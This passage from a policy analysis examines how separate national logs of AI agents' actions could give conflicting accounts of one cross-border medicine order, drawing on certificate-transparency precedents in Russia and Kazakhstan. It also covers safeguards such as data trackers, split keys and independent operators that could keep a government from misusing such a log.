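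Separate national logs with a shared format are the most realistic option, since no government has to give up control. They also make it harder for one government to hide something, because a purchase that B's ministry leaves out of its log may still appear in C's. To reduce the number of copies, countries would also need to agree which of them gets the full entry. For example, the medicine order could go only to B, where the patient lives, and C's regulator could receive monthly totals for its pharmacies and ask B about particular orders.

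### What international bodies offer so far

No international body runs a log of agents' actions or gives regulators a right to search one. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses research, and a parallel UN dialogue lets governments discuss policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents largely through news reports, so a wrong medicine delivery would appear only if a journalist wrote about it. A network of government AI institutes works on methods for testing models.

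The US and China have agreed to warn each other about some incidents. Before their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, they discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the White House announced a regular dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

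Both governments also confirmed a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, in which the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI. The quoted passages do not define an incident or oblige either side to share records.

If an agent from one country attacked the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to send a warning and ask for the agent's records, but they would have no right to receive them. A few hundred wrong medicine orders would probably not count as a threat to national security, so B's regulator would have to write to its counterpart in C and hope for an answer.

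## Can two national logs give different histories of the same event?

Two national logs can contain contradictory records of the same purchase, known as divergent histories, even if nobody has altered either log. Hash trees and witnesses only check whether each log is consistent with its own past, so both logs would pass. Linking the logs can expose the conflict and make it hard for either government to rewrite its version later. Establishing which version is true requires evidence from outside the logs.

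### One order, two honest accounts

Suppose the patient in country B has allowed an agent to spend up to €50 per order. At 10:04 the patient signs a new permission that raises the limit to €120, and at 10:05 the agent orders medicine for €90 from the pharmacy in C. The company that runs the agent reports the order to B's log, and the pharmacy reports it to C's.

The pharmacy's clock is seven minutes slow, so its records show the order arriving at 09:58, before the higher limit took effect. Its software checks permissions only after the medicine has gone out, and marks the agent as having overspent.

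| Field | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | The company in A | The pharmacy in C |
| Time of order | 10:05 | 09:58 |
| Price | €90 | €90 |
| Limit in force | €120 | €50 |
| Result | Patient authorised the purchase | Agent exceeded its authority |

Both firms reported what they believed, and both operators stored exactly what they received, but B's regulator would see an ordinary purchase where C's regulator would see a misbehaving agent.

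### Innocent and deliberate causes

Clocks are only one innocent explanation:

| Cause | How it could produce the conflict | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | The pharmacy's clock is slow | Times of other orders between the same two firms |
| Definitions | B asks only whether the agent could buy medicine; C also asks whether the price was within the limit | Each country's reporting rules |
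| Late reports | The pharmacy receives the new permission a day late | When each message arrived, and whether a correction followed |
| Identifiers | An official compares the company's entry with a different order from the same patient | Order numbers, or the hashes of the two orders |

Such conflicts would probably be common, judging by how often the two sides' derivatives reports fail to match.

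The conflict could also be deliberate. The company might backdate the higher limit to avoid paying for an agent's mistake, or the pharmacy might hide the new permission to shift the blame for a wrong delivery. A ministry could tell its regulator to record a version of events that protects a domestic firm.

Comparing many orders helps tell these causes apart. If the pharmacy's times are seven minutes behind in nearly all of 500 orders, its clock is probably slow. If the times match in the other 499, officials should look harder at this one. But a single odd entry doesn't prove that anyone lied, and a careful liar would make a false entry look like a common error.

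### Why both logs pass their own checks

B's operator can give an inclusion proof for the company's entry, and C's operator can give one for the pharmacy's. Neither proof uses anything from the other country's tree, so the contradiction cannot make either fail. It cannot make a consistency proof fail either, for the same reason.

A witness would not notice the conflict either, even if it countersigned both logs, because it checks each log separately. Comparing the logs' roots would not help, because two national logs are supposed to have different entries, so their roots will differ even when every entry is correct.

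### Linking the two logs

The simplest link is a shared order number, like the transaction identifier in derivatives reports. Software can use it to pair the entries and flag the two spending limits on the same day, and can also flag a number that appears in only one log. The number does not show which limit is right, and a firm that wants to hide a conflict can omit the number or report a different one.

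A record that both firms sign would catch the problem earlier:

1. The agent sends the pharmacy the order and the patient's signed permission.
2. The pharmacy writes a record with the order number, the price, the time and the limit it thinks applies, and signs it.
3. The company compares this with its own data and adds its signature if it agrees.
4. Each firm sends the same record, with both signatures, to its country's log.

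In the example, the company would see "09:58" and "€50" in step 3 and refuse to sign. The firms could then find the slow clock before the pharmacy shipped anything. Once both have signed, neither can report a different limit without contradicting its own signature.

However, one firm has to sign last, and it can keep the other's signature while withholding its own. Two signatures also show only that the firms agreed. Both firms could be relying on a permission that a thief signed with the patient's phone, or they could be lying together.

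The logs' operators can also record each other's signed roots. Suppose B's and C's operators do this every hour, each adding the other's latest root to its own log as an ordinary entry. If C's operator changes the pharmacy's entry a month later, the rebuilt tree will not be consistent with the old root in B's log. B's operator cannot help by quietly removing that root, because C's log holds later roots from B that were computed with it included. The two governments could still agree to rewrite both logs, unless a third country had also recorded their roots. The same exchange would expose a split view if C's operator showed its own courts a tree that was inconsistent with the root it had sent to B.

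Exchanging roots also gives evidence about timing. If the pharmacy's entry comes after B's 10:00 root in C's log, C's operator must have added the entry after B signed that root. The entry is marked 09:58, so either the report came late or the clock that stamped it was slow. The hashes prove only this order; the 10:00 time comes from B's clock, which could also be wrong.

Exchanging signed roots would add little data to each log. If 25 countries exchanged them every hour, each log would gain 24 × 24 = 576 entries a day. A signed root reveals how many entries a log has, but no names.

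Storing C's roots would not mean that B's operator endorsed C's entries. Google set a precedent with website certificates in 2016, when it opened a log for certificate authorities that browsers had stopped trusting or did not yet trust (Smith, 2016, *Certificate Transparency for Untrusted CAs*). But if the pharmacy's first report was false, recording C's roots in B's log would only preserve the false version.

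### Russia's national web certificates

Website certificates show what can happen when countries stop relying on the same institutions. A certificate authority signs a certificate to vouch that a site is genuine, and a browser normally accepts only certificates from authorities on its own list.

*Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, DigiCert revoked all 308 certificates it had issued for sites on US and UK sanctions lists, and Sectigo revoked all 164 of its own. Russia's Ministry of Digital Development set up a state certificate authority that March so that such sites could keep working.

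Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, accept the ministry's certificates automatically. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge do not, unless the user installs its root certificate by hand. MCC CS (2022) suggested on Mozilla's security mailing list, in *Russia preparing for MitM*, that Firefox accept the authority only for .ru sites, so that those sites would keep working but Russia could not impersonate foreign sites. Another participant replied that browsers include only authorities that meet the industry's common requirements, and that the ministry's did not.

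For four years few sites depended on the state certificate authority, but in June 2026 the Japanese company GlobalSign began revoking Russian certificates on a large scale. CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026) reports that by November foreign authorities had revoked about 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 organisations, and that GlobalSign was planning another round. CNews attributes the revocations to industry rules against issuing certificates to companies under EU or US sanctions. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reports that the ministry has urged people with foreign browsers to install its certificates.

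Russia's certificates also have separate logs. Using certificate data up to 15 May 2022, Jonker and colleagues found that the state authority did not record its certificates in the usual public logs. At the time, Yandex Browser relied on a public list of approved sites. The browser switched to public logs for certificates issued after 19 May, according to Yandex's *National certification authority certificates*.

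Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy* requires these logs to keep every entry, show everyone the same tree and let anyone copy the data. Yandex Browser requires a receipt from Yandex's own log, and the company plans to require a second from another log on its list. Yandex therefore runs a log, decides which other logs to accept and judges whether they follow the rules.

One website can thus have different records in the two systems. *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception* (Dirksen, 2025) describes a 2023 test that requested about 1.6 million domains with both Chrome and Yandex Browser, from one connection in Russia and one in Germany. An insurer's site, rsins.ru, sent Chrome a GlobalSign certificate and Yandex Browser a certificate from the Russian state authority, although the site's network address was the same both times. The GlobalSign certificate would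 likely appear in the logs that Chrome accepts, and the state authority's certificate in the Russian logs.

Dirksen considered whether the site was giving each browser a certificate it would accept or someone was intercepting the traffic. The study found no specific attack but could not establish how the server told the browsers apart. When accessed from Russia, 89 sites gave the two browsers certificates from different authorities at the same address, compared with 55 when accessed from Germany. The German figure suggests that many such differences have innocent causes. By late September 2024, the insurer was giving the Russian certificate to every browser, so Chrome users saw a warning.

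The comparison with agent logs is imperfect, because a site can have two genuine certificates at once, whereas the patient had only one limit at 10:05, either €50 or €120.

### What an outside observer can check

Anyone who can reach the Russian logs can copy them, check that no entries have been changed or removed, and compare the root hashes seen from different countries. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

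An observer can also scan the internet for Russian certificates that are missing from the logs. Jonker and colleagues found 170 this way in 2022, 36 of them for sanctioned sites. Scans give only a minimum count, because a server or a device on the network might show a certificate to a few chosen people and never to a researcher.

Yandex Browser's rules should block a secret certificate that has no receipt, unless Yandex changes the browser. People who install the ministry's root in Chrome don't get this protection, because Chrome doesn't require receipts for certificates from authorities that users add by hand. The ministry's root also has no built-in limit on which sites it can be used to certify, according to PingZen's *Monitoring sites on Russian Trusted Root CA (Минцифры) certificates* (2026). Chrome could therefore accept a false certificate for a foreign email service that appears in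 no public log.

Yandex says that the certificates cannot decrypt traffic. That is true of a certificate a site requests for itself, because the site keeps the secret key. But the ministry could sign a second certificate for the same site, using a key held by a security agency. EFF, a US digital rights group, therefore called the system a stopgap that also enables spying.

### How browsers blocked Kazakhstan's certificate

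Kazakhstan did intercept traffic. In July 2019, internet providers there began telling customers to install a government certificate. When someone who had installed it visited certain sites, including Facebook, equipment on the network could answer in the site's place with a government-signed certificate. The browser would then encrypt data for that equipment, which could read the data, re-encrypt it and forward it to the real site.

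That August, Whalley (2019) announced that Chrome would block the certificate even for people who had installed it. Other major browsers blocked it too. They have left Russia's authority off their lists but let users add it. This milder treatment is probably because Kazakhstan used its certificate to intercept connections, whereas Russia's authority issues certificates to sites that ask for them.

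Browser makers could protect most users because a few companies decide which certificates most browsers accept. They did not have to choose between two accounts of the past, as a court would with the medicine order.

### How should a court treat the conflict?

Suppose C's regulator fines the company because its agent overspent, and the company appeals. The court should first use the order number to confirm that both entries concern the same purchase, and then use the hash proofs to confirm that both copies are intact. It can then narrow the dispute to the time and the limit, since the logs agree on the price and conflict only on those two points.

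For each disputed detail, the best evidence comes from whoever knew it first-hand. The patient's signed permission would show the new limit and when it began, and the bank might have recorded the payment at 10:05. Together, these records would support the company's account. If the patient denied signing the permission, the court would have to investigate the phone used to sign it, and neither log would help much.

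If the company sent the same report to A, B and D, three national logs would support its account against one, but all three would repeat that single report. The pharmacy's report is independent of the company's, so the court should treat this as one account against another rather than count the logs on each side.

Track records could help where better evidence is missing. Suppose past disputes show that the company gets the limit wrong in 1% of its reports and the pharmacy in 3%, and that their errors are independent. The chance that only the company is wrong is 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.97%, and the chance that only the pharmacy is wrong is 0.03 × 0.99 = 2.97%. If exactly one of them is wrong, it is the pharmacy about 75% of the time. That would be a good reason to inspect the pharmacy first, but the calculation leaves out motives to lie and any evidence about this particular order.

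Courts may also give their own country's log an advantage. Under a 2024 EU law, courts presume that records in a "qualified" electronic ledger, which an approved provider must run, are intact and in the right order. If C is Germany and its log qualifies, German courts would presume this of the pharmacy's entry, but not of the entry in B's log unless the EU recognised B's provider. The presumption does not cover whether the pharmacy reported the right limit, so a judge would still need to see the permission to check that.

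### What should an agent do?

An agent has less time than a court to resolve conflicting records. Suppose the patient's agent tries to buy from a second pharmacy in C, and the pharmacy's agent looks up the buying agent's record. C's log lists one breach and B's lists none.

It is safer for the pharmacy's agent to treat the breach as disputed than to accept C's log. If every agent accepted its own country's log, the patient's agent would have a clean record in B and a bad one in C, whatever had happened with the first order. The pharmacy's agent can instead ask for new evidence, such as a permission that the patient signs for this purchase. It can check that signature almost instantly, without deciding who was right about the earlier order. For an expensive or dangerous medicine, it could also ask a pharmacist to decide.

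Refusing every agent with a disputed record would be easy to abuse. C's government could enter a few false breaches against a foreign company, and pharmacies would turn away that company's agents even if B's log contradicted each one. The outcome of a resolved dispute also has to reach the agents that rely on the log. Since neither operator should delete the old entry, each could add a correction that cites the other country's entry and the court's decision. Agents would then have to check for corrections before acting on a recorded breach.

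Someone also has to choose which logs an agent consults. Google publishes a signed list of the certificate logs that Chrome accepts, as Certificate Transparency's *Known Logs* describes, and Yandex keeps its own list for Russia's national certificates. Deployers would need similar lists for agent logs. If C required every agent sold there to consult only C's log, those agents would not detect that B's log contradicted it.

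## What limits would restrain a government that runs the log?

Laws and encryption can stop individual officials from browsing a state-run log, and can leave a later government with little to read. They do much less to make a government record actions it wants to hide. Some safeguards conflict with each other. For example, deleting entries early protects patients from surveillance but can destroy evidence against a ministry.

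### Collecting less

The simplest limit is a narrow scope, because officials cannot misuse entries they never receive. A log might cover only businesses' agents, or only actions that could do serious harm. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about rules for agents, suggested asking for more information from agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They compared this with the rules for people, who need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

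*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes centralising even less. Its register would identify each agent and the legal person answerable for it, while the full record of events would stay on a system that only the parties to a transaction can open.

A narrow scope also gives a government an excuse to leave things out. If B's log covers only "high-impact" actions and the interior ministry's agents buy people's location histories, the ministry can call that routine purchasing and report nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the log to cover everything government agents do, while exempting most private citizens' agents. A later government could widen the scope, but it would get only the entries made after the change.

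The sooner a regulator deletes log entries, the fewer a later government inherits. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs them. Suppose B's log gains 4.2 million entries every three months. A new government would inherit about 4.2 million entries if the regulator deletes them after three months, and 168 million if it keeps them for ten years.

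The drawback of deleting entries after three months is that evidence is lost. Some side effects of a medicine take years to appear, and a ministry that left a purchase out of the log would need to escape notice for only three months. The operator can ease the problem of omitted purchases by deleting the content of each entry but keeping its hash. A data broker with an old receipt could then still show whether the log had ever contained that sale.

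From the start, the operator could also store only hashes of what agents send and receive. If each hash included a secret random number, it would hide which medicine the patient ordered or the contents of a message to a lawyer. But investigators need times and identifiers to find an entry, and those would still show regular visits to a cancer clinic. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes the same problem on public blockchains, where an agent's activity reveals its owner's intentions and trading strategy. Removing the identifiers isn't a reliable solution either. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an exported agent record can still reveal who the customer is after losing its identifiers and the evidence engineers need for repairs.

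### Asking a judge first

A law could require a judge to approve each search. If a search targets one named patient, the judge can check whether there is evidence against that person. A search for every agent that wrote to an immigration lawyer is harder to review, because a single order could expose thousands of people the judge knows nothing about. The law would therefore need to limit how many people one order can expose.

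A dispute in Estonia shows that the software also has to block searches that nobody has approved. State agencies there use an enforcement register to request data from banks and order them to seize money. In 2025 Chancellor of Justice Ülle Madise, who reviews whether state bodies respect the constitution, found that officials had viewed 2,000 bank statements without a legal basis, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025). Her office counted tens of thousands of inquiries to banks in just over a year, ERR News' *Reform MP* reports.

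Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, then cut off access to bank data for the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering. Parliament took more than a year to approve rules on when the unit may request the data again, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, called the vote a relief and the interruption disproportionate.

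Madise had said that parliament should decide whether an agency may see bank statements, so this was arguably the right outcome. It also shows how strong the pressure to restore access can be once an agency relies on the data. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that, in the same dispute, Madise suggested that a "super-database" proposed by the unit might be unconstitutional and argued for keeping personal data decentralised. A general agent log would centralise that data.

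Judges can do little about omissions from the log, because nobody asks a court for permission to leave something out. Judges often stay in office when the government changes, but a new law can remove the requirement to ask for their permission.

### Protected records in aviation

Aviation law restricts the use of legitimately collected records. Pilots and mechanics might tell accident investigators less if a prosecutor could use their words. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) prohibits using cockpit voice recordings or statements to investigators for anything except a safety investigation. It also requires the final report to protect individuals' anonymity and prohibits it from apportioning blame.

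As an exception, a court or another competent authority may release the records if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to this and future investigations, but it may release only the data strictly necessary. The U.S. Code bars people suing for damages from using the accident board's report as evidence. Its section *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* lets a court admit a cockpit recording that the board has not made public, but only under seal, so that nobody can use it outside that case.

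Agent logs differ from accident investigations in two ways. An accident investigation covers a few people, mostly at work, while an agent log could cover millions of people in their private lives. Second, a main purpose of an agent log is to find out who was to blame. If the agent bought 200 tablets instead of 20 and B's regulator could not use the entry against the company, the log would lose much of its value for enforcement.

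B could still borrow part of the idea. Safety staff could study faulty orders with the names removed and pass nothing to prosecutors, while using an entry against someone would require a court order. This would reduce function creep, but a later government could repeal it like any other statute. It also wouldn't prevent omissions, which aircraft recorders avoid by running automatically instead of relying on the pilot to report.

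### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia's data tracker, which opened in 2017, shows people which agency viewed their records, when and for what purpose. Anyone who logs in to the state portal, eesti.ee, or its app can use it. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that each database's owner has to build its own connection, and only 22 databases have one.

On 26 November 2026, Estonia's government approved a bill to extend the data tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026). The bill still has to pass parliament. *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that the final deadline for connecting would be the end of 2030 and that people could see each lookup for three years. The Information System Authority,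 a state IT agency, would check whether agencies had connected and whether their exemptions were justified.

Pakosta said that the tracker had helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Soon after its launch, it also exposed a widespread design fault. When a family doctor opened a patient's record, the system automatically looked up the patient's close relatives too, according to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*. People who checked the tracker found lookups by doctors they had not seen for some time. Each automatic query was illegal, even though no doctor had intended to snoop.

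The tracker probably works best at deterring people who would look up records out of curiosity. In an interview with Plantera, *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Maarja Kirss of Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate gave the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour. The fine is typically no more than €100, and Kirss thinks people hold back because they know the patient can see the lookup.

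This limit is weaker against the state's own investigations. People will learn only after the proceedings have ended that investigators looked at their data. *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill also allows delays where disclosure could compromise national security. A security inquiry may go on for years. Tõnis Mölder, an Estonian member of parliament, found out only when he read his own case file that the Internal Security Service had examined his communications metadata, according to ERR News (*ISS collected Riigikogu members' comms data during investigation into MP*).

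Under the bill, the agency that made the query would also have to report it to the tracker, because it knows best why it asked. An agency that wanted to hide a query would be responsible for reporting it. The database's owner could keep a second list of queries, and the Information System Authority could compare that list with the tracker's records.

A tracker for an agent log could show the patient both the entries and the searches. The patient might then notice a missing order, which would help with careless omissions but not with a ministry's secret purchases. Searches by pattern would need special handling, because an official who searched for one clinic's customers would have looked at all of them. *VAMS* (2018) describes a way to record requests for data so that the people concerned can find them but strangers can't link them. Auditors can also read the requests and publish statistics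 about them.

### Can the operator be independent?

If a separate body operates the log, it can cut off police who break the rules. Estonia's justice ministry let investigators use the enforcement register on condition that, from 1 October 2026, people could see the inquiries in the data tracker. The police and the Internal Security Service did not finish the software in time, so on 22 October the ministry asked a separate state IT centre to close their access, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The tax authority and bailiffs kept their access because they had connected to the tracker.

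If the police had run the register, they would have had to suspend themselves. But the ministry and the police belong to the same government, and a prime minister who wanted the data badly enough could overrule the ministry. Stronger protection would require an operator independent of the whole executive.

In the US, that has become much harder. Warner's draft would give its register of agent providers to the FTC, whose five commissioners serve seven-year terms. By law, a president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege any of the three legal grounds.

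In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that protecting FTC commissioners from being fired without cause was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who must be able to fire them. The FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the commissioners' protection.

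The decision came on 29 June 2026, the day Warner released his draft. Goodman (2026) warned in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that some of the draft's provisions, especially the registration requirement, may assume the regulator is more independent of the president than it is. The same warning would apply to an FTC that held an activity log, because a president could replace commissioners who refused to open it.

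Congress may still be able to give a log operator some independence. On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new log operator would have no such tradition. But the Court also left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. An operator that fined deployers for missing entries would almost certainly exercise executive power, while an archive that only stored entries and checked court orders might not. Congress could therefore give the two jobs to different bodies.

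Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If a commission had three members from one party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one minority member to agree to each new kind of search.

The effect of a quorum rule depends on which body it applies to. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the NSA's phone records programme. This left the Board with one member, too few to act, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). The removals hampered oversight without limiting the surveillance. If the body that approves searches of the log needed a quorum, firing its members would block those searches, including urgent ones for a dangerous batch of medicine.

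That May, a judge ruled that the firings were illegal because they would make the Board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reports. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

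Europe gives its data protection regulators more legal independence, but courts can take a long time to enforce it. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. The ruling came more than two years after he lost the job and did not reinstate him.

### Escrow and split keys

If B can't guarantee an independent operator, it can keep the operator from reading the log on its own. Hadfield and colleagues' workshop designed a system in which each agent would get a pseudonymous identifier from a third-party registry. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little by itself. A neutral third party would hold sensitive data, such as the link to the patient, in escrow and release it only through due process if the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start this without a new law or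 government body.

Escrow works only as long as the third party can refuse the government's demands. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a national system of agent identities in China that would split the knowledge of who is behind an agent between two agencies. It accepts that the state can compel both, and aims to make sure that the compulsion leaves a trace auditors can check.

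Encryption can strengthen escrow by requiring several holders to cooperate. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The operator picks two random numbers, here 2 and 1, and draws the curve

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

The five holders get f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42. The operator then destroys the curve and the key. The first three holders can recover the key, which is the curve's value at zero:

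f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7

The first two holders alone learn nothing about the key, because every possible key would fit with some third share. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic that keeps only remainders.

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) tested a three-of-five system for regulators of cryptocurrency transactions. Over 30 trials, decryption took less than 200 milliseconds on average. The design records the time of each decryption and which regulators took part. The speed is useful in an emergency, but the keys barely slow a bulk search. Officials could decrypt a million entries in about 56 hours at 200 milliseconds each, unless a person at each key holder reads the requests.

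The number of holders who must agree involves a trade-off. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper one:

| Holders needed | Chance that enough give in | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

*A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024), a design for companies' login records, divides a key among groups of people. Every group must agree to use the key, but a majority decides within each group, so one person can't determine the outcome by losing a key part or taking a bribe.

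The figures in the table assume that the holders act independently. If one minister appoints all five, the chance that enough of them give in could be close to the chance that one does. A better mix would be a court, a data protection regulator, an opposition nominee, a patients' association and a foreign university.

Even then, three holders could secretly work together. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes "transparent decryption", which is meant to make every decryption produce evidence that it happened, but it relies on the holders to follow the protocol.

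Full encryption would also stop the regulator from searching for patterns, which is much of the reason to have a log. The key holders could approve a program that decrypts entries and releases only totals. None of this would reveal entries that the ministry never submitted.

### Copies outside the government

If witnesses such as universities or foreign archives kept full encrypted copies of the log, and not just its roots, they could restore the record of the medicine order after a minister had it removed, or preserve the whole log after a government closed it. They could not read their copies without the key holders' help, and they would have no record of a purchase that the ministry never logged.

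Copies also conflict with short retention, because B can't make a foreign archive delete anything. The operator can get around this by encrypting each month's entries with a new key. When the month's retention period ends, the holders destroy their shares of the key. In a three-of-five system, once three holders have done so, the other two can't recover the key, and every copy becomes unreadable. The public would have to trust that three holders had destroyed their shares, and anything officials had already decrypted would stay readable.

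Who controls the copies matters more than where they are kept. Estonia keeps backups of important state databases in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg with legal protection similar to an embassy's. This protects the records from an invasion or a disaster in Estonia, but it doesn't protect Estonians from their own government, because that government controls the backups.

### What if a later government repeals the limits?

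A legislature can quickly repeal a limit on the log, but the records already collected would remain. A log that people accepted for tracing unsafe medicines could then be used to find dissidents. A new government would also inherit the reporting duty, the software and the trained staff. The Dutch population register recorded people's religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used it to find Jews. Resistance members set fire to the Amsterdam office in 1943 but destroyed only part of the records.

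Some governments willing to do this would build their own log if none existed, but it would take them time. The Consolidated Audit Trail took 14 years, and even a much faster project would give opponents a chance to object, emigrate or stop using agents. Opponents would not have that time if a log already existed.

Lawmakers could also make the limits harder to repeal by putting them in a constitution or an international treaty. This helps most in countries with strong courts, where the danger is already smaller.

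Alternatively, the log could expire after a few years unless parliament renews it. Supporters would have to defend it at each renewal, and if parliament did not renew it, the key holders would destroy their shares. However, legislatures tend to renew such powers. The US Congress renewed Section 702, a major foreign surveillance law, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

The best protection against a later government misusing the log is to leave it little usable data. If entries were deleted after three months and the decryption key were split among several holders, a new government in B would inherit about 4.2 million entries that it could not read on its own. It could order the holders to keep their shares of the key and replace those who refused to decrypt, so the holders would need authority to destroy their shares before the government could act.

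But deletion protects only past entries. If the new government stopped the deletions, after a year it would have 15 months of records, or about 21 million entries. Patients who knew about the change could order medicine another way, but they would have no warning if the change were secret. The objection is therefore strongest against a general log that keeps entries for a long time, and weaker against a small log that deletes them quickly.

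| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Surveillance of actions outside the log | Officials can label their own actions as out of scope; a later government can widen it |
| Short retention | Searches of old entries, including by a later government | Recent entries; lost evidence of slow harms and omissions |
| Hash-only entries | Direct reading of orders and messages | Times and identifiers, which can reveal nearly as much |
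| Court approval | Casual searches and weakly justified ones | Broad orders, omissions and repeal |
| Limits on use, as in aviation | Lawful use of safety records for blame or policing | Exceptions, omissions and repeal |
| Data tracker | Snooping by individual officials; some careless omissions | Delayed notice, unreported queries and a ministry's secret actions |
| Operator separate from police and intelligence | Police searches that break the operator's rules | Pressure from the rest of the executive; new leadership |
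| Escrow | Routine access to the names behind agents | Compelled access; patterns in the remaining metadata |
| Split keys | Decryption by one official or agency | Collusion, replaced holders and omissions |
| Outside witnesses with full copies | Undetected deletion; loss of the log if a government closes it | Entries that the government never made; copies that outlast the deletion date unless holders destroy the keys |
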